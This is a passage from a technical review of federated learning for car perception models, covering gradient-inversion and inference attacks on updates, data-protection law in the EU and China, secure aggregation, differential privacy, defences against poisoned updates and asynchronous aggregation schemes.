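| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging resists these attacks by itself, and they describe even the best reconstructions as unsatisfactory. But it resists them much less when the server has the learning rate, batch size and number of passes and can simulate the training. In that case, five passes protected the images no better than one. A carmaker chooses these settings for its own cars, so the simulation column is the relevant one for a fleet. Large images probably protect the cars more than extra passes do. Image size also mattered when clients used low-rank adaptation to train only a small part of a model. The attacks succeeded on small images and failed on large ones.

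A dishonest server can recover much more by altering the model it sends to clients. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts an extra layer in which each neuron responds to images above a different brightness level. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from its neighbour's leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness lies between the two levels. If there is only one such image, the division in the example above recovers it exactly. With 1,000 such neurons and batches of 64, the attack recovered 61 of 64 photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. A variant also works when clients take several local steps. Another attack, Fishing, changes only the model's weights so that one image dominates the gradient of the whole batch, then searches for that image in the usual way.

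Guo and colleagues regard such attacks as impractical because a client can easily detect the altered model. That is reasonable for a federation of companies that each run their own software, but in a manufacturer's fleet the same company writes the software for both the server and the car. A check in the car would help against an intruder who had taken over the server, but owners would still have to trust the manufacturer or an independent auditor.

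### The dispute over practical conditions

Several research groups argue that early demonstrations exaggerated the danger. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, showed that a leading attack relied on the images' labels and batch normalisation statistics, which the server might not have. These statistics are the average and spread of the current batch, which many networks use to rescale their internal values. Without them, the attack did not produce a recognisable version of a single high-resolution photograph.

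Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues at NVIDIA then built an attack that estimates the statistics from the updates. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) tests it on nine simulated clients with between 1 and 512 chest X-rays each. Only the client that trained on a single image leaked it. In later rounds, reconstructions from the other clients looked like real X-rays but matched none in the training set. On this evidence, a car that sends an update after one or two unusual scenes runs a much greater risk than one that first collects several hundred images, and a data centre, which trains on far more, runs even less risk.

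Until recently, all of this evidence came from classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, report what they believe is the first test on object detectors. They attacked YOLOv8-nano, a smaller version of the YOLOv8x detector described earlier, as well as RetinaNet and DETR. They favoured the attacker by using one image, one training step and known labels. Under normal training, the reconstructions from all three detectors showed only noise or vague colour. The attack recovered a faint outline from YOLOv8-nano when the client used fixed normalisation statistics, but developers do not normally train it that way.

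To test whether poor attack design explained the failure to recover images, Valadi and colleagues also moved step by step from random noise to the true image. At each point they checked whether a step towards the true image reduced the gradient mismatch more than the best of ten random steps of the same size. For YOLOv8-nano, the best random step did better 97% of the time in normal training but never did with fixed statistics. In normal training, an attacker starting from noise would therefore have almost nothing to guide the search. The test takes less than half as many computing passes as a single full attack, and a developer can run it on images from its own test cars before involving customers. However, at 224 × 224 pixels it failed to distinguish vulnerable classifiers from resistant ones.

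The detector result is encouraging but narrow. Valadi and colleagues used one target image per setting, and their YOLOv8-nano had random, untrained weights. The images were everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Several of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and so benefits from reassuring results. Published attacks on driving images are hard to find, even though papers such as *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (2025) name gradient leakage as a threat to connected autonomous vehicles.

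Stronger attacks also weaken the argument that practical conditions protect clients. *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) treats a client's many small training steps as one large step, which avoids a slow simulation. With eight local steps, this attack ran five times faster than the simulation-based one. The approximation requires small steps, and the paper advises against it at high learning rates. *AGIC* also combines updates from different passes over the same data. This could matter for a car that keeps its images for several rounds, since each new update gives the server more evidence about the same scenes. Compressing the updates is not a reliable defence either. *Images in Motion?* (2025), a study of video leakage, cites an attack that works on heavily compressed gradients.

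The more serious objection is that an attacker may already know what the clients' data looks like. Ren, Deng and Xie (2021) reported in *GRNN* that they used a generative network to recover images of 256 × 256 pixels from batches of 256. Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks that use learned knowledge of the data, partly because the server may not know what the clients' images look like. Guo and colleagues likewise doubt that an attacker could obtain a similar dataset. But a carmaker already has similar data from its test fleet and public driving datasets, so this reassurance doesn't apply to driving.

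A generator can also mislead the attacker. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, one generation-based attack still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object. A sharp image of a street may therefore show only what streets usually look like. To demonstrate a leak, an attack has to recover details that the generator could not have supplied without the real gradient, such as the characters on a number plate.

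On present evidence, an honest server is unlikely to recover a recognisable street scene from the update a car sends after training a modern detector on hundreds of large images. Nobody has shown this directly for driving data, and the conclusion doesn't extend to tiny local datasets or altered models.

### Learning about people without rebuilding an image

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was included. An attacker with a photograph from a particular driveway might learn that a participating car had recorded it. Someone who has only the finished model can also try this, so it is harder to prevent than an attack on the server's incoming messages. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based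 Autonomous Driving* also lists source inference, in which the attacker tries to determine which client held a given record. In property inference, the attacker looks for general features of a client's data, such as frequent snow or left-hand traffic, which would give some indication of where a car is driven.

An update may reveal its sender even after the sender's name is removed. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) examines how a server could match updates to individual vehicles from their statistical patterns. Its experiments used a benchmark of human movement instead of vehicle data, so the success rate on real cars is unknown. The paper also warns that some evaluations of defences protect the gradient of one batch, although the client transmits the total change after local training. Such tests overstate how much privacy remains. Secure aggregation, which shows the server only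 the sum of many updates, and differential privacy, which limits any one participant's influence, address parts of this problem.

### When an update counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A recording of a face clearly qualifies, but whether a list of model weights does depends largely on what someone could extract from it.

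In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data by querying the model. The assessment covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and developers are expected to document their evidence. In its 2025 paper on federated learning, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sees a benefit in leaving raw data where they are but warns that updates can leak personal information.

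In a Swedish project described by Valadi and colleagues, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information and that gradient inversion could expose it, though it acknowledged that such attacks are difficult. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as developers assess the specific risks.

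A carmaker would therefore need evidence about its own detector, batch sizes and server, not just the general claim that recordings stay in the car. If its server also logs which car sent each update, the carmaker will find it harder to argue that the update does not relate to an identifiable person.

### Sending updates across borders

Whether an update counts as personal data also affects where a company may send it. Personal data can leave the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that the destination protects them adequately, as it has for Japan. For countries without such a decision, such as China, the exporter generally needs safeguards like the Commission's standard contractual clauses and has to check that they work in practice. An update that counts as personal data needs a legal basis for the transfer, as a recording does, but these rules don't cover truly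 anonymous updates.

China's rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, favour processing data inside the car unless there is a real need to send them out. "Important data" under the rules include video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting them. Later rules eased the export of small amounts of ordinary personal information, but exporting important data still requires the assessment.

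NVIDIA's platform sends only the model across the border, which avoids the most obvious transfer. The model's legal status is less certain, because the 2021 rules do not specifically address weights trained on important data. Chinese law also covers more than individual privacy. Its category of important data includes traffic around military sites, so an update that reveals nothing about any person could be anonymous in Europe and still raise a security concern in China.

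## Protecting updates, and what protection costs

A carmaker can hide each car's update from the server with secure aggregation, or limit any one car's influence on the model with differential privacy. Secure aggregation barely affects accuracy, but it stops the server from checking whether a car has sent a faulty update. Differential privacy protects people even from someone who studies the finished model, but it lowers accuracy, and the loss can be greatest for cars with unusual data.

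### Adding up updates that the server can't read

The server needs only a total to compute a federated average. In the earlier example, cars A, B and C returned 1.20, 1.10 and 0.40. Multiplying each value by that car's image count gives 720, 330 and 40. These add up to 1,090, and dividing by the 1,000 images gives the shared value of 1.09.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) showed how a server can compute such a total without access to the individual values. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A and B agree on 400, A and C on 300, and B and C on 200.

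| Car | Weighted value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | +400, +300 | 1420 |
| B | 330 | −400, +200 | 130 |
| C | 40 | −300, −200 | −460 |
| Total | 1090 | 0 | 1090 |

The cars can mask their image counts in the same way. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range and reveals nothing about the original. Every weight in the model needs its own mask. Each pair of cars agrees on one short secret, and both expand it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to exchange millions of masks.

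If car C loses its connection before sending anything, the server receives 1420 and 130. Their sum of 1550 still contains the 300 and 200 that C's masks should have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its secret key into shares at the start and give one to every other client. If enough clients remain, the server can use their shares of C's key to rebuild C's masks. It then subtracts the extra 500 and gets 1050, the correct total for A and B.

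A late message could then reveal a client's value. If C was only slow, and its −460 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server can add 500 to get C's value of 40. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. The server may ask the other clients for shares of either a client's private mask or the key used to generate its paired masks, and an honest client never hands over both for the same client.

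Protection roughly doubles each client's traffic in a large group with a large model. The server's computing time depends mainly on how many clients drop out. With 500 clients and 100,000 values per update, Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype server took 2 seconds when none dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the update, so for a detector like YOLOv8x, with 68 million weights, the same program would need about 12 hours per round at 10% dropout. The prototype used a single processor thread, and a real server would use many, but cars drop out often enough for the extra work to matter.

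Later protocols reduce this overhead. *LightSecAgg*, published in 2022, rebuilds the combined mask of the remaining clients in one step instead of handling each dropout separately. Other designs need only a few clients to help remove the masks, so most cars could disconnect as soon as they had sent their updates.

### What the total still reveals

Once car C has dropped out, the total of 1050 covers only A and B. Car A knows that it contributed 720, so the other 330 must be B's. Cryptography can't prevent this, because anyone who knows the sum of two numbers and one of the numbers can work out the other. In a group of three, any two cars that cooperate can work out the third's number in the same way.

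Secure aggregation needs a minimum number of participants. If the server might be colluding with almost a third of the clients, Bonawitz and colleagues require more than two-thirds to finish each round, so that the total always combines values from at least a third of the clients. In a federation with only two clients, like NVIDIA's, the method can't hide the clients' updates from each other.

A dishonest server operator could also invent participants. If every other car in the group were fake, the operator would know all of the real car's masks. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this with a trusted registry that ties each key to a real client. A carmaker would normally issue its cars' digital identities, so owners who want protection from the carmaker would need an outside body to run the registry.

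Another approach divides trust among several servers. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) studied a method for handling non-IID data in which each car reports how strongly each weight reacts to its images. They found that a server could use these reports to infer which traffic signs were in a car's data, with 50% to 84% accuracy. Signs for school or animal crossings give some indication of where a car drives.

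In PPFLex, a system by Yuca and colleagues, each car splits its values into three random pieces and sends one to each of three servers. Car C's value of 40 might become 500, −700 and 240. Each server adds up the pieces it receives from all the cars, and the servers combine only these totals. If a car disconnects after sending its pieces, there are no masks to repair. On German and Belgian traffic signs, accuracy was close to that of the unprotected method. The protection depends on the servers' operators not pooling their pieces. Yuca and colleagues suggest the carmaker, a mobility company and an independent provider as operators, but a carmaker would have to persuade the other two to take part and car owners to trust them.

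Ordinary encryption protects updates from eavesdroppers but not from the server. *FedPylot* (Quéméneur and Cherkaoui, 2024) encrypts the messages between cars and server, but the server decrypts and reads each update. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. In *SecureDrive-FL*, a study of driver monitoring, encrypting every weight of a small model made training take 3.3 times as long. Encrypting only the largest weight changes took just as long, because sorting the changes used up the time saved.

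### Differential privacy, step by step

Secure aggregation produces an exact total, so the finished model may still reveal whether a particular car's recordings were used to train it. Differential privacy limits this. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied it to federated averaging with this definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

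M is the whole training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in whether they include one client, and S is any set of models that training might produce. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much one client can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, if training without one car had a 1% chance of producing some result, adding that car could raise the chance to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, or about 55% when ε is 4. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as treating an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy.

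In each round, the server picks clients at random. Each client trains as usual, then measures the length of its change to the weights, treating all the weights as one vector. If the length exceeds a set limit, the client scales the change down to that limit, which is called clipping. The server averages the clipped changes and adds random noise to every weight. The noise is proportional to the clipping limit, because that is the most any one client can contribute. An accounting method then adds up the privacy loss over all the rounds. *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes this combination of clipping and noise as the de facto standard for federated learning.

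The privacy budget can last for many rounds if each client takes part only rarely. McMahan and colleagues calculated that with a million users, 1,000 of them per round and noise equal to the clipping limit, ε is 1.17 after one round and 1.28 after a thousand. With 10,000 users per round, ε reaches 3.06 after a thousand rounds. Including more users in each round makes the average less noisy but uses up the budget faster.

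Differential privacy works best with very many participants. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on data from 763,430 users. Without protection, the model reached 17.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. With an ε of 4.6, it reached the same accuracy but needed about 5,000 users per round and roughly 60 times as much computation. *Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer, Klein and Nabi, 2017) likewise found only a small loss of accuracy when enough clients took part. Google now uses the technique in its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty models in use, two of which were also trained with secure aggregation.

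Driving models are harder to protect because they are larger. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but noise is added to every weight, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. For YOLOv8x, that square root is about 8,200. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, a round would need about 8,200 cars to bring the noise in the average down to the size of the largest change the cars could make together. Fewer might be enough over many rounds, because random errors partly cancel out. Training only 1% of the weights would reduce the figure to about 820 cars. A federation of five companies could hardly hide a whole company's contribution this way and would have to protect individual vehicles or recordings instead.

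The choice of what unit to protect matters as much as ε. Client-level protection covers everything one car contributes, while example-level protection covers only a single image, which is little help to an owner whose driveway appears in hundreds of them. Pedestrians may get less protection than either level suggests. If fifty participating cars pass the same person every morning, a guarantee with an ε of 1 per car weakens to an ε of about 50 for the fifty cars together.

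### How clipping silences the snowy car

In the three-car example, training changed the shared value by +0.20 in car A, +0.10 in car B and −0.60 in car C, which drives in snow. The unweighted mean is −0.10. With a clipping limit of 0.25, car C's change shrinks to −0.25 and the mean becomes about +0.02. Clipping therefore reduces car C's influence enough to reverse the direction of the update, even before the server adds noise. With noise equal to the clipping limit, the typical error in the three-car average would be 0.08, or five times the change that remains.

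A limit of 0.60 would preserve car C's change in full, but would raise the typical error to 0.20, twice the mean change. McMahan and colleagues explain that the limit would ideally exceed the size of nearly all updates, but a higher limit needs more noise. A developer who sets the limit to suit typical cars will mostly clip updates from cars whose data differ from the majority's.

More cars from the snowy region would help, because differential privacy hides only what depends on a single participant. If hundreds of cars need similar changes, the model can still learn what those changes have in common. But the guarantee prevents it from learning much about a hazard that only one car has recorded. To train the model on such a hazard, a developer would have to record or simulate it without relying on customers' cars.

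Ren and Zhang show that with the noise added for differential privacy, the bound on the model's remaining error never falls to zero, however long training continues. The bound grows with the learning rate and with the squares of the clipping limit and the noise level, so halving the clipping limit reduces the bound to a quarter. The proof assumes an unrealistically simple, bowl-shaped error surface and leaves out the harm that a low clipping limit does to cars like C.

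### Automotive measurements

*SecureDrive-FL* gives the clearest automotive figures. Its six simulated clients trained a model to recognise ten activities, such as texting or drinking, from images of drivers. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with ordinary federated averaging to 80.0% with differential privacy, which also made training take 23 times as long. The headline ε of 4 applies to a single round. The total over all 120 rounds was about 49, so high that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. The guarantee also covers individual images rather than drivers, and each client held many images of the same three to five drivers.

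*FedSecureFormer* (2025) reports that adding noise to federated training, at an ε of 6.3, reduced accuracy by only about 4% in a model that detects cyberattacks on connected vehicles. This result looks too good, because the noise was 0.001 times the clipping limit, a thousand times weaker than the noise that gave McMahan and colleagues an ε of around 1. Performance fell sharply once the noise exceeded 0.5 times the limit, so a meaningful privacy guarantee would probably have reduced accuracy much more.

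*RoadFed* (2025) tests a system that detects dangers on the road. It uses local differential privacy, in which each participant adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the server. Accuracy stayed below 90% when the privacy budget, ε, was under 0.2. It was about 5% higher at 0.8 than at 0.4, and the paper gives 0.8 as the best balance. This budget applies to a single query, so a vehicle that contributes repeatedly would use up more.

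*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* examines how clipping and noise affect a server's ability to tell which client sent an update. Its human-movement experiment has ten clients, so a random guess would identify the sender 10% of the time.

| Protection | Model accuracy | Sender identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | about 100% |
| Clipping only | 94.4% | 12.7% |
| Clipping, noise 0.1 times the limit | 93.0% | 14.8% |
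| Clipping, noise 0.2 times the limit | 89.6% | 16.4% |
| Clipping, noise 0.5 times the limit | 66.5% | 15.8% |
| Clipping, noise equal to the limit | 38.2% | 14.8% |

Clipping seems to have provided all the protection against this attack, and adding noise brought no further benefit. That is puzzling, because clipping only shortens an update, and the attack rescaled every update to the same length before analysing it. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on clipping alone. The paper acknowledges that the noise levels that preserved accuracy give only a loose formal privacy guarantee. With so few clients, more noise soon ruined the model.

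In *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Alshammari, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) claim strong privacy with little loss of accuracy at an ε of 0.1. Their formula adds noise to each client's weights but has no clipping step. Without clipping, one car's influence has no upper limit, so no amount of such noise guarantees a finite ε. Their listed settings include neither a δ nor a total privacy budget for the 20 to 70 training rounds.

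The study's accuracy figures also contradict each other. One table shows accuracy rising from 86.5% at an ε of 0.1 to 89.2% at 1.0, as expected, since a higher ε means less noise. Another shows it falling from 31% to 22%. Elsewhere, test accuracy with differential privacy is 35.8% for camera images and 17.5% for segmentation images, yet the conclusion puts it above 90% for both. The study's federated network gives one label to a whole image, so it couldn't have marked out lanes and objects pixel by pixel. The study is not good evidence that a driving model can combine strong privacy with high accuracy.

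Published results by object class would be more useful for safety, but they are hard to find. Alshammari and colleagues have a section on class-specific performance, but it lists the number of samples in each class instead of the accuracy. They do report how well predicted and true areas overlapped for their central model, which had no added noise. It scored 0.85 for roads and only 0.35 for pedestrians. If noise does more harm to classes that are already difficult, an average could hide a serious loss for pedestrians. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* shows that noise can harm classes unevenly. In its test on predicting high blood pressure, strong noise lowered the score for healthy people more than the score for patients. A carmaker should therefore compare the scores for pedestrians, cyclists and other important classes with and without the protection.

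### Faulty and hostile updates

The server also has to handle bad updates. A car may send one because of a misaligned camera, wrong labels or a software fault that produces absurd numbers. An attacker who controls some cars may also send bad updates deliberately, which researchers call poisoning, to try to ruin the shared model or plant a backdoor. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when a certain pattern appears in the image.

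A plain average offers no protection. If a fault in car A changes its value from 1.20 to 50, the unweighted average of the three cars jumps from 0.90 to about 17. The median, or middle value, is 1.10 before and after the fault. A trimmed mean discards a set share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With three cars and one value removed at each end, it also gives 1.10. For a real model, the server calculates the median or trimmed mean separately for every weight. Another rule, Krum, compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

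*SecureDrive-FL* compares several of these defences on its driver-monitoring task, with two of the six clients sending poisoned updates.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93.8% | 10.4% |
| Encryption of all weights | 95.8% | 13.8% |
| Differential privacy | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4% | 91.4% |
| Krum | 84.4% | 90.2% |

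Encryption didn't protect against poisoned updates, because the server added them up along with the others. Differential privacy helped, because clipping limits every client's influence, including a hostile one's. The trimmed mean worked best and took no longer than ordinary averaging. Krum scored higher under attack than without one, which is odd and suggests that its results vary a good deal from run to run.

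The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, but it reduced the undefended model to guessing among the ten activities, which a developer would notice at once. The table therefore gives little evidence about a more careful attacker who leaves ordinary accuracy intact. The comparison also leaves out the median.

These defences can also discard legitimate updates. Car C's value of 0.40 is a correct result of training on snow, but the median of the three cars' values would still be 1.10 if C had returned 0.90 or −5. From the numbers alone, the server can't distinguish a car with a broken camera from one that drives where few others do. In *SecureDrive-FL*, the clients differed mainly in which drivers they had recorded, so the trimmed mean's good score without an attack doesn't show how it would treat a car with very different roads or weather.

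### Checking updates without seeing them

The server has to compare individual values to find a median, but secure aggregation is designed to hide them. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can therefore submit any parameters, and that the server may have no data of its own to test the result. Bonawitz and colleagues expected a server to notice obviously broken totals and repeat the round with other clients. They conceded that smaller distortions, such as a client doubling its values, would be hard to detect. If car C sent 80 instead of 40, the shared value would be 1.13 instead of 1.09, which wouldn't look suspicious.

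The simplest remedy is to test the combined model. *SecureDrive-FL* proposes measuring the model's error on a clean set of images after every round, and discarding the round if the error differs from its usual level by more than three standard deviations. This test doesn't require inspecting individual updates. But rejecting a round also discards its valid updates, and the test doesn't identify the car responsible and can miss a backdoor that the clean images don't trigger.

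The server could also divide the cars into groups and receive one total per group. With 1,000 cars in 50 groups of 20, it could take the median of the 50 group averages. This would improve checking but reduce privacy, because each car would be hidden among 20 cars instead of 1,000.

Range proofs preserve more privacy. A car sends its hidden update with a cryptographic proof that the values lie within agreed limits, which the server can verify without learning the values. This would also support differential privacy by letting the server confirm that cars have clipped updates it can't see. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a single proof would require more resources than their entire protocol. Cryptographers have since developed much more efficient proofs, but the computation each car must do still grows with the number of weights. A proof also shows only that an update is within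 the limits, so Car C's false value of 80 would pass. An honest but unusually large change would have to be clipped.

Several servers, as in PPFLex, could check the updates jointly while the values remain split into pieces. Each server can do addition alone, but multiplication and the comparisons needed for a median require the servers to exchange messages, so robust rules need much more communication than averages. Yuca and colleagues assume that all cars are honest and leave protection against hostile ones to future work.

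A server with trusted hardware can process updates in an enclave, a sealed area of its processor that runs an approved program and hides the program's data even from the server's operator. Cars could verify which program was running before sending it their encrypted updates. The program could then decrypt them, compute a trimmed mean and release only the result. This needs far less computation than cryptographic proofs, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the approved program. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing and memory use.

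*Secure FLOATING* (Khan and Ozbay, 2025) checks the sender instead of the update. Nearby vehicles and other road users share their planned movements for the next few seconds, and their neighbours compare these plans with their own predictions. The system splits model updates into secret pieces and counts only those from participants whose plans a majority of neighbours have endorsed. In simulations of up to 8,000 participants in New York, up to 75% of endorsements succeeded even when half of the participants were attackers. The system predicts movements and doesn't train a driving model. A car could also report its route accurately and still send a poisoned update, or one based on data from a misaligned camera.

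## Deciding how long to wait for slow cars

Federated averaging combines updates once per round, so the server has to decide when to end each round. If it waits for every car, the round lasts as long as the slowest car takes. If it ends the round sooner, it must either discard late updates or merge them into a model that has since changed.

### Why updates arrive late

Many cars will train only while parked, because driving needs the same computer. A commuter's car may have power, a good connection and an idle processor only at night. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives a range for phone models that starts at 500 rounds. At one round per night, 500 rounds would take more than 16 months.

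A car may also finish training in an underground garage with no signal, or lose coverage halfway through an upload. Some cars also have slower processors. The earlier estimate of 42 hours for ten rounds of YOLOv8 training on a slow car is just over four hours per round, so if the owner drives off after three hours, the update has to wait for another night.

Roadside servers add another delay because cars soon drive out of range. *Exploring Traffic Pattern Variability in Vehicular Federated Learning*, by Fittipaldi, Couto and Costa, used real traffic counts to simulate two districts in the Rio de Janeiro area, each covering 3.7 square kilometres. The average trip lasted 246 seconds inside one district and 197 inside the other. A YOLOv8x update takes about nine minutes to send at 4 megabits per second, so the average car would leave before it could upload one, even if it had already finished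 training. It would have to collect the model on one visit and return the result on another.

### Waiting for everyone, or until a deadline

Synchronous aggregation is simple, and all the updates in a round start from the same model, but each round must wait for the slowest client. In *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning*, the 2021 study of steering prediction, one of the four simulated cars had no graphics processor and held up the other three. Synchronous training took 5,983 seconds, compared with 669 seconds for asynchronous training.

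That comparison overstates the time lost to waiting. Cars that trained alone, and so never waited, took 5,903 seconds. Most of the time saved must therefore have come from giving the slow car less work, possibly because the asynchronous cars trained on a sliding window of the latest 2,000 images.

Waiting for more cars also brings diminishing returns. In *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021), Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues found that increasing the number of clients per round from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of rounds by less than half.

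The server can limit the wait by setting a deadline. In one common variant, it invites 30% more clients than it needs and closes the round once enough have replied. Nguyen and colleagues object that this wastes the work of clients that reply too late and favours fast ones. In the three-car example, closing the round before car C reports gives a shared value of 1.17 instead of 1.09, and the snowy data have no effect.

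Cherukuri and colleagues measured how missing clients affect accuracy on BDD100K, where YOLOv8 reached an mAP of 61.5 with all eight clients. The score fell to 58.6 without the largest client, which holds about half of the labelled cars, and to 47.8 without the two largest, which hold three-quarters. Leaving out the two smallest, which hold under 2%, lowered it to 59.1, a surprisingly large drop for so little data. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the fall to 47.8 is too large to dismiss as chance.

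A deadline probably does the least harm when different cars miss it each time, because if the same cars always miss it, the model never learns from the roads they drive on.

### Merging each update on arrival

Asynchronous aggregation does away with rounds. The best-known version is FedAsync, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, introduced. Whenever client k returns a model wₖ, the server computes

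w_new = (1 − α) · w_old + α · wₖ

The merging weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the server can reduce it for late updates. Xie and colleagues tested one discount that divides a starting weight by the square root of (1 + staleness), where staleness is the number of versions by which the update is late. Another, the hinge, keeps the full starting weight up to a chosen staleness and then cuts it sharply. With their settings for image recognition, an update four versions late kept its full weight, and one five versions late kept an eleventh. Each client also adds a penalty to its training error for moving far from the model it received.

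Suppose the shared value is 1.09, the starting weight is 0.6 and car C returns 0.40. The result depends on how late the update is:

| Versions late | Merging weight | New shared value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.883 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.952 |

Car C holds a tenth of the images. A merging weight of 0.1 would have moved the value only to 1.021, so even when its update is eight versions late, the car counts for twice its share of the data. A car with a misaligned camera would have the same influence. But if the server merges two more updates at a weight of 0.6, car C's share of the model falls from 0.60 to about 0.10. The model therefore shifts towards whichever cars reported last, and its quality on snow could depend on when the developer saves a copy for release.

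The discount for late updates can also reduce the influence of places with poor coverage. If a car in a mountain valley always reports eight versions late, each of its updates gets a third of the weight of an update from a city car that has the same number of images and always reports on time. If the city car also reports ten times as often, it has roughly thirty times the influence. Lowering the starting weight would reduce the swings but leave this ratio unchanged. A developer can check for this problem by adding up the merging weights for each region and comparing the totals with the regions' shares of the data. The server would need to know roughly where each update came from, which slightly reduces privacy.

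Xie and colleagues tested FedAsync on small photographs and on text, with 100 simulated devices and delays of up to 4 or 16 versions. Longer delays slowed learning, but in the worst case FedAsync still learned about as fast as federated averaging. They drew the delays at random, so no device was more likely to be late than any other. On the road, a car's lateness is related to its data, because the valley car is late for the same reason its images are unusual. *Aggregation Delayed Federated Learning* (2021) adds that discounting late updates doesn't completely remove the harm they do to FedAsync.

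### Collecting updates in a buffer

FedBuff, which Nguyen and colleagues developed at Meta, is a compromise in which clients start and finish whenever they can, but the server updates the shared model only after collecting a set number of their changes in a buffer. A buffer size of ten worked well across their tests. With a buffer of one, the server merges each change as it arrives, as *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2022) notes.

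With a buffer of three, the changes from cars A, B and C (+0.20, +0.10 and −0.60) average −0.10 and move the shared value from 1.09 to 0.99. Car C can no longer lower it to 0.676 by itself. But if car A sends two changes of +0.20 and car B sends its +0.10 before car C reports, the buffer fills without car C and the value rises to about 1.26. Car C's change then goes into the next buffer, one version late. The buffer limits the effect of any single change, but cars that report more often still contribute more changes.

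Nguyen and colleagues found FedBuff more than three times as efficient as synchronous training and up to 2.5 times as efficient as FedAsync. But a later comparison suggests that avoiding the wait doesn't guarantee a better model in the same time. In *FedPSA*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same simulated time with 50 clients, the slowest of which took up to 50 times as long to respond as the fastest. On two collections of small photographs, FedAsync scored 7 to 12 percentage points below federated averaging. FedBuff, with a buffer of five, roughly matched federated averaging on the easier collection and scored 2 to 4 points below it on the harder one.

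The buffer also helps privacy by allowing secure aggregation, in which the server can read only the sum of the cars' updates. This isn't possible when the server merges each update on arrival, because it then has to read each one. A buffer of ten hides each car among only ten, so a developer who wants more privacy needs a larger buffer and has to update the shared model less often.

Asynchronous training also makes differential privacy harder. In the method of McMahan and colleagues, the privacy budget lasts for many rounds because the server picks clients at random. An asynchronous server has to accept updates from whichever clients send them, so Nguyen and colleagues add noise in a way that doesn't depend on random selection.

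### What the proofs assume about delay

FedAsync and FedBuff both have convergence proofs, which show that the gradient of the overall error becomes small as the server makes more adjustments. Both proofs assume that no update is ever later than some fixed maximum. Their upper bounds on the remaining gradient include terms that grow with the square of that maximum, so doubling the longest delay can quadruple those terms.

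Buffering K updates before each merge divides an update's maximum lateness, counted in model versions, by K, rounded up. If an update could be 40 versions late when the server merges each one on arrival, it can be at most 4 versions late with a buffer of ten. The update is just as late in hours, but the shared model has changed fewer times in the meantime.

A car left at an airport for a month breaks the assumption unless the server limits how far behind a car can be. In *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning*, a car more than six versions behind must fetch the current model and train again, while a car less than two versions behind must keep training before it reports, so that fast cars don't flood the server. The six-version limit restores the assumption, but a car too slow to meet it never contributes.

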